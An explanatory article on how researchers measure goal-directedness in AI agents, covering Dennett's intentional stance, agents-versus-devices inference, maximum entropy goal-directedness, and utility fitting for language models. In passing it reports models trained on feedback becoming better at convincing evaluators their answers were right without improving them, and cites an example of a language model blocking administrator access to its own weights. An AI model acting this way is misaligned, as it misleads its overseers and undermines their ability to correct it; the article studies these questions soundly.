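# Measuring goal-directedness in AI agents: tests of behaviour, tests of internals, and their dependence on a formal model

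## What it means to say that a system has a goal

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at some outcome. Engineers, biologists and philosophers have argued about it since the 1940s, using examples such as homing missiles, salmon and thermostats. Researchers in artificial intelligence have recently tried to quantify it in AI agents, which are programs that take many actions in a row with little supervision. Some tests examine only what an agent does, while others examine its internal workings. Critics doubt that either kind measures a property of the agent.

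Much of the recent work starts from an example in which a mouse sits in the middle of a small grid, with a block of cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or misses it. Suppose it always moves towards the cheese. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) assume that this behaviour looks goal-directed and ask how goal-directed it is.

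A single success is very weak evidence that the mouse wants the cheese, since a mouse that always turns left succeeds half the time. Repeated success with the cheese in different places is better evidence, but the mouse might just be following a smell and would walk past a wrapped piece. An experimenter could test for this by wrapping the cheese. She could also look in the mouse's brain for a state that represents the cheese and guides the mouse's movements.

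### Why the answer matters for AI

An AI system can do harm by competently pursuing something that nobody intended, or by making mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The report calls this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In goal misspecification, the goal itself is a poor stand-in for what the developer or user meant. For example, in one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

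The coin agent kept its skill at finding its way and used it to reach the wrong place. More skill would only have taken it there faster. An agent that bumps into walls needs a different remedy, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which sort of failure is more common. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

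$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, which is high when the model repeats the same wrong answer, and variance, which is high when its answers scatter. Their score, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance, from 0 (every mistake is consistent) to 1 (none is). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

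That forecast needs some care, because bias is weak evidence of a goal. A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it every time without pursuing any goal. The tasks also needed known right answers, because bias is defined relative to a right answer, so a goal that lay outside the tasks would not have shown up.

Experts disagree about whether the word "goal" applies to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts on categories of risk, one of which was AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. One respondent attributed the harm to human values that training imprints on the model, and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another counted any harmful action outside human intention as the pursuit of a goal, however the goal arose. A third argued that when an agent writes itself a checklist to carry out a person's request, a subtask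 on that list is still the AI's goal and can conflict with what the person wanted. These respondents may well expect the same behaviour from the same system but differ over what to call it, so researchers have to settle what counts as a goal before they can measure goal-directedness.

### The mouse as a formal model

A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. A policy can be random. For example, a mouse might go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. Researchers write down a goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and not getting it is worth −1, this mouse's average utility is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$. The average is 0 for a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin and 1 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese.

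On a longer grid the mouse needs several moves. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models this kind of step-by-step choice. At each step, the current state (where the mouse and the cheese are) and the mouse's action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the mouse got to where it is. If the mouse cannot see the state and can only smell which way the cheese lies, the model becomes a *partially observable* MDP.

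A *causal Bayesian network* draws the same story as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Call the cheese's position $S$, the mouse's move $D$ and the result $T$. The position influences the move, and position and move together settle the result, so that

$$P(S, D, T) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(T \mid S, D).$$

The arrows matter when somebody intervenes. If an observer sees the 0.8 mouse go left, the chance that it gets the cheese is 0.8, because the move is evidence of where the cheese is. If she picks the mouse up and puts it on the left-hand square, the chance is 0.5. We get 0.5 from the network by deleting the factor $P(D \mid S)$ and setting $D$ to "left".

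A *causal influence diagram* labels each variable in the graph as a chance event, a decision or a utility. The cheese's position is a chance event, the mouse's move is a decision, and the utility depends on the result. The diagram contains no probabilities for the decision, so a policy has to supply them. Anyone who relabels a causal Bayesian network in this way is therefore hypothesising that the mouse makes its move for the sake of the result. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, that measures how well such a hypothesis predicts the moves.

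If the mouse is simulated and controlled by a neural network, researchers can also examine the network itself. Training sets the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. For each input, the network then computes further numbers, its *activations*, layer by layer until it arrives at a move. A researcher can check whether the activations encode the cheese's position, or the square the mouse is heading for. A *mechanistic test* uses weights or activations in this way, while a *behavioural test* uses only what the system does.

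In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such tests measure only how well a formal model fits. They compare the mouse to a large language model, with a server in place of the grid and blocking administrator access to the model's own weights in place of the cheese. However, anyone can list the few squares of a grid, while nobody has a comparable list for a server and the people who use it.

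### Patterns in behaviour or causes inside the system

Most behavioural tests draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed his view using the example of a chess computer. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent can predict the machine's next move. From the *physical stance*, she traces its electrical states using the laws of nature. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, though only this stance can predict a breakdown. From the *design stance*, she follows the program, assuming that the machine works as its builders intended. From the *intentional stance*, she treats the machine as a rational player, asks what it is trying to achieve and what information it has, and predicts the best move. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was still useful to an opponent of the good chess programs of 1971. People predict what animals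 will do in the same way. If a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can say which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain.

In 1971 Dennett left open whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, because the predictions are the same either way. Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that a system is a believer in the full sense of the word if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to being a believer. He did not think this made belief subjective, because although people can choose whether to adopt the stance, how well it predicts is a matter of fact.

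The rival view holds that a goal is a state inside the agent that causes its actions. Rajcic and Søgaard connect mechanistic tests with this tradition, which includes Donald Davidson's work on reasons as causes and models of agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions. If this view is right, an observer can predict an agent's behaviour well and still be wrong about what causes it. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which scan the terrain as though planning a route, then stalk their prey by long detours during which they lose sight of it. Experiments showed that they do this without planning, by following a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view that happens to lead them to the prey. Attributing beliefs and desires to the spiders would predict the hunt quite well, but Okasha thinks it would hinder our understanding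 of it.

Psychologists have looked for behaviour that would reveal an inner goal. Okasha reports Anthony Dickinson's two criteria for a rat that presses a lever for food. First, the rat should press less after an experimenter has made that food unappealing to it. If it keeps pressing as before, it is acting from habit. Second, if the food comes to depend on a different action, the rat should be able to learn the new connection. Okasha finds the second criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn what causes what. He doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural criteria, because the link from inner representation to outward behaviour is too indirect.

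The two views come closer together for complicated systems. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank as easily as the heat in a room, so its one internal switch is hardly "about" temperature. Dennett imagines giving it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, fewer interpretations of its internal states fit, until in practice only one is left. On his account, then, a system can behave in rich and predictable ways only if its internals meet demanding conditions. Whether a trained neural network meets those conditions in a form that researchers can find is an empirical question.

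### The goal that fits anything

Dennett raises the example of a lectern as an objection to his own account. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and this would correctly predict that it stays where it is. Dennett replies that this story adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

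The mathematical version is harder to shrug off. Take any policy that picks a definite action $a$ after each history $h$ of what has happened so far, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy scores 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. (If some action could prolong the run and so gather more points later, the utility must also stay at 0 after the first departure from the policy.) A mouse that runs in circles and never goes near the cheese perfectly maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those circles. A mouse that moves at random also maximises a utility function, one that gives every outcome the same number.

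Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, concluded that a system may maximise expected utility without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. He was criticising the use of coherence arguments, which say that whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give those things consistent values and maximise the expected sum. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same observation using a creature that only twitches, but argues that coherence arguments still imply some pressure towards goals. That dispute is about what sort of AI people will end up with. The observation matters for measurement however the dispute is resolved, because everything will count as having a goal under a test that allows any utility function.

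Every test must therefore restrict the goals it allows. It could allow only utility functions that are simple to state, or only those that depend on the state of the world and not on the agent's own movements. It could also require the goal to predict behaviour better than a mechanical description does. Each restriction excludes the circling mouse, but the researcher has to choose one, because the system under test does not determine which to use.

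### From feedback to AI safety

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a machine uses the effects of its output to correct its course. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, follows the theory that Richard Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and others developed in the same spirit. On this theory, the signs of a goal are plasticity (the system reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different paths) and persistence (it makes up for disturbances on the way). Biologists also wanted a respectable way to talk about purpose, and in 1958 Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for it. Ernst Mayr located the goal in a program the organism had acquired through evolution. Philosophers of biology later lost interest in goals and turned to functions, which Okasha attributes partly to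 the decline of cybernetics. In AI the subject came back through inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2000 for inferring a goal from behaviour, and then through worries about safety. After Shah's argument of 2018, alignment researchers reviewed the scattered literature and by 2021 had drawn from it five tests for any definition of goal-directedness. Goals must be a narrower class than all utility functions. The more goal-directed a system is, the greater the advantage of explaining it by goals rather than by mechanism should be. A more goal-directed system should also adapt better to change, look further ahead and work more efficiently, though it needs only a minimal ability to succeed. Formal scores for trained systems followed within a few years.

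### Four questions in one

"Does the mouse want the cheese?" combines several questions that a test may or may not address. One is whether the mouse has a goal at all, and some formal definitions cover only that, with a yes or a no. Another is which goal it has. Tugby borrows an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing ever emerges. The crouching is consistent with the cat being after a mouse or a bird. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the second question and assumes that there is some goal to find.

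MacDermott and colleagues ask instead to what extent a system pursues a goal, so a mouse that heads for the cheese eight times in ten scores lower than one that always does. Rajcic and Søgaard object that definitions tend to confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. A hungry mouse with a blocked nose and a well-fed mouse that wanders about may each find the cheese half the time, so counting successes will not tell them apart.

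## Goals as predictors of behaviour

The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and a person can't tell from them where it will play next. The assumption that the network wants to win fits in one line and rules out most moves. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) use this example in *Agents and Devices* to argue that there may be a strong case for taking Dennett's intentional stance towards a system even if it only reacts to the current position and never searches ahead.

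On the predictive view, a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal predicts what it does. A claim about goals is then a prediction about the system's next actions, which anyone can check by watching. People can test it without agreeing on what a goal looks like inside a mouse or a network. The view can also account for the *Portia* spiders that hunt by a rule about horizontal lines. If that rule predicts the spider's behaviour better than a plan to catch prey does, the rule is the better description. The predictive view is useful for deciding whether to deploy an AI agent, because that decision depends mostly on what the agent will do in situations that have not come up yet.

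To quantify goal-directedness this way, a researcher has to specify what a goal predicts and which rival prediction it must outperform. Orseau and colleagues compare predictions from goals with predictions from mechanical rules, while MacDermott and colleagues compare them with random choice.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues imagine an observer who watches a system receive inputs $x$ and produce outputs $y$, one step at a time. She considers two families of hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that turns the history so far directly into probabilities for the next output. An *agent* has a utility function and picks the best action for it, apart from some mistakes. The observer doesn't know which device or which agent she might be looking at, so she averages over each family, weighting every member by how plausible it was beforehand. Call the resulting predictions $M_d$ for devices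 and $M_g$ for agents. If she starts from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

The experiments take place on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), where a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device responds to its last move and the contents of the cell ahead (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons), which gives 24 possible contexts. With four possible responses to each, there are $4^{24}$, roughly $10^{14}$, deterministic devices. The observer learns the responses by counting. If the triangle has been in a context $n$ times and moved left on $k$ of them, the device family gives "left" a probability of $(k+1)/(n+4)$ the next time. So she starts at a quarter for each move and grows more confident as the triangle repeats its responses.

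An agent in this world wants one of the four balloons. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square. She assumes that the agent takes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1 because she doesn't know how careless it is. If the agent makes no mistakes in $T$ steps, this averaging lowers the probability she assigns to its moves by a factor of only $T+1$. Not knowing which balloon it wants lowers that probability by at most another factor of 4, and each step where two moves are equally good lowers it by a factor of 2.

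Orseau and colleagues score each family's prediction of a path by its negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the family gave to the whole path. Scores are in nats, and lower is better. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between the two scores.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million to 1 for a device |
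| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 944 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

When the triangle takes the direct route to the magenta balloon, the scores differ by $18.16 - 11.31 = 6.85$ nats. Since $e^{6.85} \approx 944$, an observer who started with even odds would put the probability that the triangle is an agent at $944/945$, or about 0.999. An observer who started out thinking agents a thousand times rarer than devices would end up near even odds.

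The triangle's detour to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of goal-directedness than its direct route to the magenta one, even though the detour took almost twice as many steps as necessary. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and no simple set of reactions would get the triangle there. The predictive view should give this result, since an agent can pursue a goal inefficiently.

I'd trust the verdict on the wall-follower less.

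 The best agent in the running was one that wanted a balloon, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The gap of 25 nats therefore counts against a desire for balloons and leaves a desire to avoid walls untested. Orseau and colleagues do discuss that reading, and prefer the device because "turn when there is a wall in front" is so simple a rule. (Their table gives the gap as 17.24 nats, which doesn't match their own likelihoods, but the triangle comes out as a device either way.)

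The random path has a similar problem, because guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$ nats, better than either family. The formula allows only devices and agents, so the 12 to 1 odds in favour of a device compare two poor explanations. Orseau and colleagues also let an agent change goals halfway, which reverses the result for one other path.

For systems in general, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every computable device and giving each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its program in bits. Some of those programs plan ahead. The observer can rewrite any agent as a device with a planner inside by adding a fixed number of bits to the program, so even an endless record of clever behaviour can favour the agent only by a limited amount. She could penalise devices for computing time, but because this scheme doesn't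 penalise agents for planning, everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on what the observer knows and how much she can compute.

A large family of goals allows the trick with the circling mouse again. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove a version of it that covers beliefs as well as goals. For any deterministic behaviour, there is an imagined environment and a goal for which that behaviour is the only optimal one. They construct these by supposing the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently destroy its chance of success. They present this result as a challenge to the 2018 test, which McGregor also worked on.

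The theorem weakens tests of consistency more than tests of prediction. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose a test of consistency that checks whether a system's physical dynamics fit the reading that it holds beliefs and acts optimally on them. McGregor and colleagues accept that a framework of this kind cannot rank the readings it permits. A predictive test gives an observer a way to choose between them. A goal that encodes a whole behaviour takes about as long to write down as the behaviour itself, so an observer who favours short descriptions has no reason to prefer it to a description of the system as a device that lists the same moves.

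### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

If a mouse reaches the cheese in 99 of 100 runs, the hypothesis that it always makes the best move fails completely, because it gives the one failed run a probability of zero. To be useful, predictions based on a goal have to allow for mistakes.

MacDermott and colleagues get their looser prediction from the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the options. Under the principle, one chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that meet the known constraints, to avoid assuming anything more. Here the constraint is a level of competence, expressed as an average utility $u$. For every $u$ that some policy could attain, from the worst to the best, they find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. The collection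 of these policies, $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$, covers the range of behaviour one might expect from a system that pursues $U$ with more or less skill.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the score of the best predictor in that collection, minus the score of a uniform guess:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

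The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ stands for the variables that directly influence a decision, such as the position of the cheese, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over what the system does under its policy $\pi$.

When there is only one decision, the maximum entropy policies have a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

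The number $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. At $\beta = 0$ the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. When $\beta$ is negative, the policy favours worse options.

Now take the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, with +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. A model mouse goes to the cheese with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + e^{-\beta})$. The best predictor matches the real mouse, so we set this to 0.8, which gives $e^{2\beta} = 4$ and $\beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Both mice then have an expected utility of 0.6. The score is

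$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 \text{ nats}.$$

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, $\beta$ tends to infinity and the model predicts every move with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Ten typical runs of the 0.8 mouse give 1.9 nats, or odds of about 7 to 1. Ten runs of the perfect mouse give odds of 1,024 to 1. The mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the goal of getting the cheese, because it gets the cheese half the time, no more often on average than a mouse that tosses a coin.

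However, the score depends on what the goal is compared with. MEG compares it only with random choice, so a mechanism that simply turns towards the smell of cheese would score the full 0.69. The observer in *Agents and Devices* would at least have considered the mechanism as an explanation.

### What follows from the definition

Utilities have no natural unit, so a score shouldn't change when utilities of +1 and −1 are relabelled as +2 and −2. MEG stays the same when $aU + b$ replaces $U$, for any $a$ other than 0. A policy that is as random as possible at one level of $U$ is also as random as possible at the corresponding level of $aU + b$, so the set of predictors doesn't change. MacDermott and colleagues had to build in this property because they adapted their measure from maximum causal entropy, a method of inverse reinforcement learning by Brian Ziebart and colleagues. Putting a known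 utility function straight into the older formula makes the units matter. The perfect mouse then gets a log score of −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and a higher score of −0.018 with utilities of ±2, although its behaviour is the same.

MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy always belongs to the collection and scores 0 against itself. Its maximum is $\sum_D \log |\text{dom}(D)|$, which a system reaches if it follows the only optimal policy. If several policies are optimal, the score is lower, because the system could more easily have succeeded by accident. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every policy is optimal and scores 0. The mouse that moves at random therefore doesn't count as goal-directed just because it "maximises" a constant. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions and options, so a score of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing the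 size of the task.

A system also scores 0 for any utility that its decisions cannot affect. For example, a mouse might go left whenever it rains and right whenever it is dry. Its moves can be predicted perfectly from the weather, but every policy leaves it with the same amount of rain, so the only maximum entropy policy is the uniform one. To score above 0 on MEG, a system's behaviour must be predictable from the assumption that it acts for the sake of a variable, not just from the variable itself.

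A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. The measure is scale invariant and $a$ can be negative, so a goal and its opposite always get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be accidental, and that failing every time is not accidental. For anyone who disagrees, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than random. A later measure, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), does give such behaviour a negative score. The unsigned version has some merit for safety work, since a system that reliably works against a goal is at least as worrying as one that ignores it.

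### When nobody knows the goal

Researchers often suspect that an agent has a goal without knowing exactly what it is. They may think, for example, that a recommender system is trying to influence what its users like, but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues consider a class of utility functions and use the highest MEG that any of them achieves. The class can contain every utility function over some chosen *target variables*. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three: one that prefers cheese, one that prefers no cheese, and one that is indifferent. If an agent takes instructions, the target variables should include the instruction. Otherwise, an agent that faithfully follows different instructions each time will appear to have no goal.

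MEG leaves the system's own actions out of the target variables, which rules out a trivial goal that would fit any behaviour. However, the score then depends heavily on which variables the researcher picks. A high score means that some goal in the class predicts the behaviour well, but it doesn't establish which goal the system has, because several goals can fit the same behaviour. This is a long-standing problem in inverse reinforcement learning.

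The unknown-goal version leads to a theorem about means and ends. Suppose that some variables $\mathbf{S}$ carry all the influence and information between the decisions $\mathbf{D}$ and a target $\mathbf{T}$, so that anyone who knows $\mathbf{S}$ learns nothing more about $\mathbf{T}$ from the decisions. Then

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathbf{T}}(\mathbf{D}) \leq \text{MEG}_{\mathbf{S}}(\mathbf{D}).$$

The proof converts any goal about $\mathbf{T}$ into a goal about $\mathbf{S}$ by assigning each value $s$ the average utility of the outcomes it leads to, $U^S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U^T(t)$. Every policy has the same expected utility under $U^S$ and $U^T$, so the two functions have the same maximum entropy policies. MacDermott and colleagues call $\mathbf{S}$ a *pseudo-terminal goal* because the system treats $\mathbf{S}$ as it would treat an end, although $\mathbf{S}$ is only a means.

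The condition about carrying *all* the information is stricter than it looks. The perfect mouse gets its cheese by moving to the correct square, yet it scores 0 towards its own position because it ends up on the left and right equally often, as a random mouse would. The mouse's position determines whether it has the cheese only in combination with the cheese's location, and towards that pair the mouse scores at least 0.69.

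A researcher can find evidence now of an AI system's plan for next year, because the plan must already show up as goal-directedness towards the state of the world tomorrow. But she needs a description of tomorrow's state that leaves out nothing relevant. She also can't tell from the score whether the system values that state for itself or for what comes later.

### Computing the score in a cliff world

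With many decisions in a row, the value of a move depends on later moves, which are themselves partly random. MacDermott and colleagues handle this in a Markov decision process with *soft value iteration*, an algorithm due to Ziebart that works backwards from the last step. There, the value of an action is just its expected utility. At each earlier step $t$, it is

$$Q_t(d \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{d'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_{t+1}(d' \mid S_{t+1})\big) \,\middle|\, d, s\right].$$

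The logarithm of the sum is a softened maximum. As $\beta$ grows, it approaches the value of the best next action, which ordinary planning would use. The model policy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_t)$. For every attainable expected utility there is exactly one maximum entropy policy, and it has this form, so searching the whole collection only requires searching for a single number, $\beta$.

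That search is easy, because the slope of the predictive score with respect to $\beta$ is the real system's expected utility minus the model's. The algorithm raises $\beta$ when the real system does better than the model and lowers it when the system does worse. The curve has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. When the goal is unknown, a neural network can stand in for the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights along with $\beta$. This second search can get stuck, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

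MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal square is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment tested policies that make a random move with probability $\varepsilon$, for values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The known-goal score, which uses the environment's own reward, fell from 2.4 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to 0.20 at 0.5 and almost zero from 0.7 on. The unknown-goal score fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to about 0.1. Both scores fell as behaviour became more random, as a measure of goal-directedness should.

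The same policy scores 2.4 for the reward it was built to earn and 26.1 for a goal that the network produced, so the second predicts the agent's moves far better. One likely reason is that a random step beside the cliff loses a lot of reward. This lowers the policy's average reward, and the model policy that matches that average may then be much more random than the agent's. If so, a system that otherwise pursues a known goal consistently can score low for that goal because of a few slips that lose a lot of reward.

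The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The known-goal scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall by the number of policies that do well on an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal. The small rise at the end doesn't fit that explanation. The unknown-goal scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official goal did. With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score averaged 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. A network able to represent the true reward should have scored at least as well, so the search probably failed to find the best utility function.

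CliffWorld has 40 squares, and the experiments ran on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable for systems with many variables. The measurement also requires access to the environment. Recorded runs can replace the policy in the formula, but someone still has to try other policies in the same environment to learn what they would achieve. This could be the harder requirement for an agent that deals with customers or a live computer network.

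MEG is also limited by the situations in which the system is observed, because it averages over the states that the system actually visits. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different states, and their scores can then differ by any amount. A mouse that follows smells and a mouse that wants cheese get the same score as long as nobody wraps the cheese to hide its smell. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour, but they leave this to future work.

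### Utilities fitted to language models

Formal tests of this kind have mostly been run in small environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, make this point about the agents-and-devices test and try a related method in more complex environments. Researchers have applied the predictive idea more directly to large language models by asking them to make choices.

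Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer. Models sometimes change their answer when the options change places, so the researchers used both orders and recorded how often each outcome won. They then gave every outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. For two outcomes $x$ and $y$, the gap between the averages, measured against their combined spread, is

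$$z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}},$$

and the prediction is that the model picks $x$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers chose the averages and variances that brought these probabilities as close as possible to the observed choices. The fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back, and did so better for larger models. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

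That is a strong predictive result for choices between described outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether it extends to other behaviour. They fitted utilities to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translate texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one promising an outcome the model had ranked high and the other an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promises.

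The results gave no reliable evidence that the models were working for the outcomes they said they preferred. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models were able to do better work, since work produced after an explicit appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

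A defender of the predictive view can accept all this. The utilities failed to predict a new kind of behaviour, so on this view the models are goal-directed towards those outcomes when they choose between descriptions, but show no sign of it when they write. It's less clear why the prediction failed. A model might treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as empty words, in which case we could infer little from the experiment about what it would do for a real reward. But the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, and that work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work they produced when no cause was named. They evidently took some notice of what their work was for, though Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that the models had probably been trained to reject.

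## Goal-directedness as the use a system makes of its abilities

Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't distinguish the hungry mouse with a blocked nose from the well-fed mouse that wanders about. If neither does better than chance, both score 0, even though only the hungry mouse is trying. Performance depends on both a system's abilities and how fully it uses them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which may fail consistently just because they lack the ability to succeed.

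In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This definition does not require a model to have feelings. A model is "willing" in this sense if it does in a large task what it has shown it can do in a small one.

### Dividing out ability

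Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) places an agent's performance on a scale between random behaviour and the best the agent could have done:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average total reward. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is what the agent receives with its own policy, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what it would get by picking actions uniformly at random, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the most that any policy with the agent's level of ability could get. Random behaviour scores 0, and an agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if they are so poor that it does the task badly.

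Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 10, 8 and 7 cm high. It knows which block is the tallest but has to measure the others, and its measurements have a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The best tower is 18 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 18, 17 or 15 cm, and the average is 16.67 cm.

When the agent's only job is to find a block's height, it takes four measurements and averages them. With that much care it would confuse the two shorter blocks 3% of the time, and its towers would average 17.97 cm. In the building task, however, it measures each block once, confuses them 17% of the time and averages 17.83 cm. So

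$$\text{GD} = \frac{17.83 - 16.67}{17.97 - 16.67} = \frac{1.16}{1.30} \approx 0.89.$$

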